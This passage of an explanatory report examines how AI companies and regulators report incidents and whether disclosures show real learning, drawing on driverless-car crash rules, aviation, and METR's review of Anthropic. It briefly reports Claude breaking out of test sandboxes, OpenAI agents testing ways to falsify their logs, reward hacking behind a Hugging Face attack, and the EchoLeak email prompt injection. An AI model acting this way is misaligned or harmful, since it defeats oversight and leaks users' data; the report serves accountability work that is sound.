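
But the order also sets a threshold of harm, because it only requires reports of crashes. If a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus or drove into a closed freeway lane without hitting anything, Waymo would not have to report it under the order. NHTSA can still investigate such failures, and its separate recall rules also apply.

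The public gets more information about crashes than about any other kind of AI incident covered here. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* provides a downloadable file that names the company and vehicle and describes what happened, so readers can look for similar crashes involving the same company. They can't do this with California's summaries, which are anonymized.

The file has two weaknesses as evidence of whether companies learn. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the version of the driving system and parts of their account of a crash confidential, and an outsider may need the version to tell whether the crash happened before or after a fix. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive, so the file shows the number of crashes but not the rate.

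Crash counts are hard to compare over time because the reporting rule changed. Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash involving an automated driving system. The current order exempts some crashes that cause $1,000 of damage or less, mainly those in which another vehicle hits the automated one. If a company's total fell that summer, the new rule may explain part of the drop.

### What federal rules could replace

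Congress has not passed a general law requiring AI companies to report incidents, but a future federal rule could replace the state reports. California's law lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if it is at least roughly as strict. The federal standard does not have to require companies to send reports to California, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

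One national standard would spare companies from reporting the same event to several states under different deadlines. But the public would learn less if federal officials kept all the reports confidential and California had none left to summarize. The SB 53 conditions quoted by Counsel Stack do not require the federal standard to include public summaries.

The White House has pushed harder against state laws. In a presidential order, it seeks to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, IAPP reported when New York passed the RAISE Act. The order does not repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Doing so would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. The administration also wants a single federal law to replace differing state laws.

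Some members of Congress want a more active regulator. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local that a federal AI safety institute should regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the Hugging Face attack. That would go further than incident reporting by letting the government set rules for how companies train their models. For now, lawmakers have little power to obtain the facts about an incident. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI after the attack, with little success.

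### Which of the five tests can the public apply?

No law discussed here requires a company to tell the public what caused an incident involving a chatbot or an AI agent, what the company changed in response, how widely it applied the fix or whether the fix worked. California's summaries may show that a type of incident has happened again, but not whether it happened at the same company or for the same reason.

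The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires come closest to an exception. If a company rewrote its framework after an incident, readers could compare the two versions and see what it now promised to do differently. But the framework would still be what Argyris and Schön call an espoused theory, a company's own account of how it acts, and readers would have no way to check that account against its behavior.

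For driverless cars, readers can see from the crash file whether a company keeps having the same kind of crash, but not whether such crashes are becoming rarer per mile. The descriptions often don't reveal whether the crashes share a cause. If a defect leads to a recall, the public can use the company's filing to judge the stated cause, how strong the fix is and how much it covers. The filing can also show that every car received the update, but not whether the update worked.

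## What disclosures would let outsiders tell learning from patching?

AI companies have at some point published most of the kinds of information that most AI postmortems leave out. For example, OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, and the Claude Code team published figures on reversed code changes. But companies have hardly ever published all of this information for one incident.

### The information each test needs

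| Test | Disclosure that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Cause | Each contributing cause, how long it had existed, who had noticed it before and what came of their warning |
| Action | Each corrective action in checkable words, with the cause it addresses, the person or role responsible and a due date |
| Scope | The other products and teams the company checked, and what it found |
| Follow-through | At a fixed later date, whether each action is complete, late or dropped, and what effect it had |
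| Recurrence | Links to earlier incidents that share a cause, with the exposure over which the company counted them |

What a company needs to fix depends partly on whether anyone had warned it about the problem. If nobody at the invented medical assistant company knew that prompt edits skipped the safety tests, the company needs better ways to find such gaps. If an engineer had pointed out the gap and a manager had postponed the work, the company knowingly left it open, and adding the missing test would not change how it makes such decisions.

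Exposure figures are easy to get wrong because they should count only occasions when the failure could have happened. For example, in its September account of Claude's break-ins during security tests, Anthropic explained that all four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. Disclosing this shared cause helps outsiders judge recurrence.

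Anthropic's first search found one break-in per 47,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online. Its wider search found one per 120 million transcripts of all kinds. The second, much lower rate is a poor measure of the risk, because about 98% of the transcripts in the wider search showed no sign of internet access. The wider search does show how thoroughly Anthropic looked.

### One incident, two reports

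Suppose the medical assistant gives 50,000 answers a day that should include a warning about a drug combination. In the three days before the pharmacist's post, 60,000 of the 150,000 answers left out the warning. The company could publish a typical postmortem that week, or a fuller report a month later with a follow-up after a year.

| Test | Typical postmortem | Fuller report and twelve-month follow-up |
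|---|---|---|
| Cause | A prompt edit had an unintended effect | Prompt edits had skipped the tests for 14 months; an engineer asked to change this in March, and a manager postponed it to protect a launch date |
| Action | "We are strengthening our testing and monitoring" | The release software will block untested edits (head of release engineering, by June 30); 500 new test questions; a daily count of warnings |
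| Scope | Not mentioned | Checked four other products; two had the same gap |
| Follow-through | Not mentioned | Two actions on time and the daily count ten weeks late; 388 of 400 later edits went through the tests, and 12 used an emergency route around them |
| Recurrence | Not mentioned | Three incidents in the next year, against two in the year before; use tripled; one of the three came from an emergency edit |

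A reader of the typical postmortem learns what triggered the incident and that the company restored the old prompt. When the company reports "strengthening," it could mean adding a barrier to the release software or sending an email to engineers. If no incident occurs in the following year, the reader still can't tell which the company did, or whether it was just lucky.

The fuller report shows that the incident rate fell by half, from 0.11 to 0.055 per million answers that needed a warning. The count of incidents went up, but the number of those answers rose faster, from about 18 million a year to 55 million. The company looks worse at first because the report includes the higher count and discloses that a manager put off the fix.

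That isn't strong evidence of improvement either. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of the five incidents would have had a three in four chance of falling in the busier second year. The chance that three or fewer of them would do so is:

1 − (5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25) − 0.75⁵ ≈ 37%

Serious incidents are usually too rare to show whether a fix worked, so the follow-up needs a measure with many more observations. Suppose pharmacists checked 10,000 randomly chosen answers from the month before the incident and found 200 without a needed warning, and the same check a year later found 80. Chance alone would typically move the difference by about 17 answers, so a fall of 120 is almost certainly real.

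The fall might still have come from a newer model rather than the fixes. The edits that the barrier blocked would be a more direct sign. If the release software had blocked nine edits during the year, three of which would have removed warnings, it would have kept failures from reaching users.

The fuller report also shows that one of the 12 emergency edits caused an incident, while none of the 388 tested edits did. This was a recurrence, because an untested edit had again reached the public. It lasted 40 minutes rather than three days because staff saw the daily count fall. A reader could reasonably conclude that the company had learned a good deal but should still close the emergency route or test emergency edits within minutes.

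To tell whether the company's priorities had also changed, a reader would need to know what happened the next time a safety test threatened a launch date. A disclosure such as "failed tests delayed four launches, by 19 days in total" would be some of the best available evidence of double-loop learning.

All of this assumes that the company's figures are true and that it didn't leave out a fourth incident. Other industries have had decades to work on that problem.

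### Tracking, near misses and device rules

The NTSB, which is investigating Waymo's school-bus violations, can recommend safety changes but cannot order them. It addresses each recommendation to a named organization and keeps a public record of what the organization did about it. A recommendation stays open until the NTSB decides that the response is good enough or gives up on getting one. Each recommendation has a public status, such as "Open—Unacceptable Response" or "Closed—Acceptable Action". When a recommendation goes to the Department of Transportation, the department must by law reply in writing within 90 days.

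By the NTSB's own count, recipients have acted acceptably on roughly four in five of its recommendations. That is higher than the 45–70% of actions that hospitals carry out after their own investigations, though the NTSB may recommend changes that are easier to agree to. An "acceptable" rating also measures only the response to a recommendation, so it does not show that accidents became rarer.

Public tracking can't force a reluctant industry to act, either. The NTSB began calling for automatic systems to prevent train collisions after a crash in Connecticut in 1969. Congress didn't require them until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railroads finished installing them in 2020. But anyone could see from the public record that the fix had already been proposed.

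Aviation also has the best-known system for learning from near misses. Pilots, controllers and other staff can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, attribute its success partly to the fact that it is run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the aviation regulator, the FAA, generally can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source did.

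NASA runs a confidential near-miss system of the same design for railroads, but it did poorly there. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI could easily repeat aviation's success. AI developers compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. Their staff also have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programs.

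A voluntary system can't supply a reliable rate, because nobody knows how many near misses go unreported. Overlapping systems can help. Wei and Heim (2025), in a longer version of the paper, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's records, which draw on at least ten reporting systems besides the main one. No such estimate exists for AI incidents.

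AI companies could roughly estimate how many failures occur in total by comparing two sources. Suppose a company's monitors detect 80 failures of one kind, users report 50, and 40 appear in both lists. The monitors caught 40 of the users' 50, or 80%. If they catch the same share of all failures, there were about 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The estimate will be too low if monitors and users tend to catch the same obvious failures, but it is better than treating the 80 as complete.

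The rules for medical device makers come closest to meeting the five tests. In the United States, these companies must investigate the causes of defects and complaints, act to prevent a repeat, check that the action doesn't make the device less safe, and review whether it worked. They must also keep records of each step, which inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask to see. Under such rules, an AI company would have to do more than announce a fix before closing an incident. It would also have to look for side effects, like the loss of coding ability that followed Anthropic's limit on message length.

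The public rarely sees these files, although the FDA publishes recalls and warning letters. The rules also don't guarantee good practice. Flaws in corrective-action procedures have for years been among the problems FDA inspectors cite most often at device makers. But inspectors can find them only because the rules require companies to keep records.

### Proposals for AI incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need to know to find the causes of an agent's failure. They sort causes into three groups:

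- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its system prompt and the software around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use the term for patterns in behavior and don't claim that agents think like people.

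Each group of factors requires different evidence. A record of the system prompt helps identify system factors, and a copy of the web page helps identify contextual ones. The model's written reasoning can help identify all three, although it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report include the exact version of the model and system, basic facts about the tools, and activity logs with private details removed. They say developers should keep complete logs, training details and a history of changes, and give them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators might also need access to the model itself to re-create the failure.

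Researchers showed that an attacker could exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, by sending an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't tell from the public notices whether the fix blocked one kind of email or made Copilot better at separating its user's requests from other people's text. To judge that, investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and a record of how Microsoft had changed Copilot's defenses.

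Companies have to keep logs long enough for them to be useful. At the time of the paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers can arrange for AI companies to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an investigation begins or when agents do riskier work, such as handling money. Keeping logs longer does reduce privacy. But the invented company could not have compared answers a year apart if it had deleted the first set, and in August 2026 Anthropic found a break-in from January only because it still had the transcript.

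Many of the causes in earlier cases were organizational or supervisory, but none of the framework's three groups is specifically for such causes. The aviation accident scheme it borrows from has four levels, two of which cover the organization and its supervisors. Investigators applying the framework to the attack on Hugging Face would look at the reward for cheating, the shared download service and the agents' decisions, but they might not ask what executives did with warnings about monitoring.

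The reporting form that Sidhu and colleagues propose would partly fill this gap, because its list of suspected causes includes organizational context and gaps in governance. Another strength is that reports can be updated. The body that receives the first report gives it a number, and follow-up and final reports carry the same number, so a promise and its outcome end up in one file. Reporters mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown, so they can file early without claiming certainty.

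The form also records separately when an incident began, when someone detected it and when the system was working normally again. With those dates, a reader could check whether a company was getting faster at noticing failures, even if failures kept happening. Detection is worth tracking because it often depends on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also recommend logs that reveal any tampering, which seem more necessary now that OpenAI's agents have tested ways to falsify their own logs.

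For outsiders to apply the five tests, such a form would need to list every corrective action with its owner, due date, current status and measured effect. Most AI proposals focus on finding out what happened. Following up on the fixes would add little work by comparison, since the company should be tracking them anyway.

Wei and Heim warn against using one reporting system both to learn from incidents and to punish companies for them, because people who expect a fine will say as little as possible. Other industries mostly run separate systems. For AI, that could mean mandatory reports of serious harm to a regulator and voluntary reports of near misses to an agency that cannot penalize anyone.

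### What private access adds

METR has tested how much difference confidential evidence makes. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, not Anthropic's safeguards, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

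The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the published report would have trusted the monitoring too much. Weak monitoring matters for incidents as well as for overall risk, because a company that misses some of its failures will report a better record than it has.

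The review also shows the limits of this kind of access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they would not have learned of anything the company left out of both versions. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, although it did neither. The public hasn't seen the withheld examples and has to rely on METR's judgment of them.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a veto. Even preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal incidents, as when Anthropic found its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR.

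The next reviews gave the public firmer conclusions but little of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, which is valuable because readers at least know where the gaps are.

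An example from the same month shows how a public summary can mislead without being false. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company could describe the effect of a fix in the same way, by reporting whether a number was above or below a threshold but not how close it was.

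Some critics think METR is the wrong organization for the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and that the two organizations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its criticism of Anthropic's monitoring suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. But Gyges is right about access. An AI company can end a voluntary arrangement just when it has the most to hide, whereas the NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

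### Objections to fuller disclosure

Lawyers will object that a list of causes and ignored warnings would help anyone who wants to sue. They can point to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came after the company had published a long account of the Hugging Face attack. Wei and Heim describe firms that kept fewer records because they feared lawsuits, and a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

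The law can protect an analysis of an incident without hiding the facts. US law bars people from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still sue and obtain the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule could cover an independent body's findings about AI incidents. Protecting everything a company writes would go too far, because fear of liability can make companies more careful. Wei and Heim cite a study that found complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where firms had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

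Security is a better reason to withhold details, at least for a while. A precise account of how agents escaped a sandbox could help someone repeat the escape. Software companies usually publish after they have fixed the flaw. METR (2026) did so with two near misses of its own, a stolen access key and a failed attempt to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. This works less well for a weakness in a model, because there may be no complete fix. The company could then publish the general cause and the status of its work, and give the method only to investigators.

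Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for the November redactions. The concern is legitimate for training methods, but few of the five tests require disclosing them. A competitor gains nothing from learning that prompt edits skipped a safety test. Usage figures are more sensitive, so a company could publish them as an index, with the first year set at 100. Readers could still work out that the invented company's incident rate had halved.

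Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other, and Wei and Heim include its effect on sharing safety information among the questions lawmakers should settle. Much of the risk comes from information about prices, customers and future products, which incident reports don't need to include. Companies could also avoid exchanging information directly by reporting to an independent body that publishes the lessons. Only that body should see the due date of a corrective action if it would reveal when an unreleased product will launch.

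The hardest objection to answer is that companies will write these reports to make themselves look good. They could choose flattering measures, describe each cause so narrowly that it never recurs, or leave out incidents that nobody else has noticed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post in the thezvi newsletter, praises Anthropic for volunteering alarming information, but only on the assumption that it didn't leave out the worst without saying so.

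Vague rules make it easier for companies to avoid disclosing problems. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that answered a regulator's questions about defects with confusing language and denials. One of them later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the attackers had also taken the encryption key.

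Three requirements would make a flattering report harder to write. Companies would have to choose the outcome measure in the first report, before they know the result. An independent body would check a random sample of incidents against the original logs, including some the company had rated minor. Every follow-up would also have to list late or dropped actions. These requirements would not stop determined fraud, but a company takes a greater risk by publishing a false figure than by making a vague promise.

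### What to publish and what to show in confidence

| For the public | For an independent body, in confidence |
|---|---|
| Contributing causes, and whether anyone had raised them before | Messages, interviews and the names of those involved |
| Each corrective action, the role responsible, its due date and its status | Code and other proof that the fix works as described |
| Which other products the company checked | Unrepaired flaws it found in them |
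| Outcome measures, with sample sizes and results | Test questions, and the conversations or logs behind the results |
| Related incidents and their rate, or an index of it | Exact usage figures |

The public column names roles, not people, because readers would blame a named engineer for the incident, and a good investigation is supposed to look beyond human error. Test questions belong in the confidential column so that nobody trains models on them. Anthropic's blackmail tests became less informative because of such training.

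A company would not need to do all this for every fault. The invented company might publish a fuller report on its one or two worst incidents a year and a few lines on the others, as long as the independent body could question how it sorted them.

That body could keep the evidence confidential and still give every corrective action a public status, as the NTSB does. It could also state what it asked to see but did not receive. Readers would then know that the barrier in the release software exists and that someone outside the company has tried to get an edit past it.
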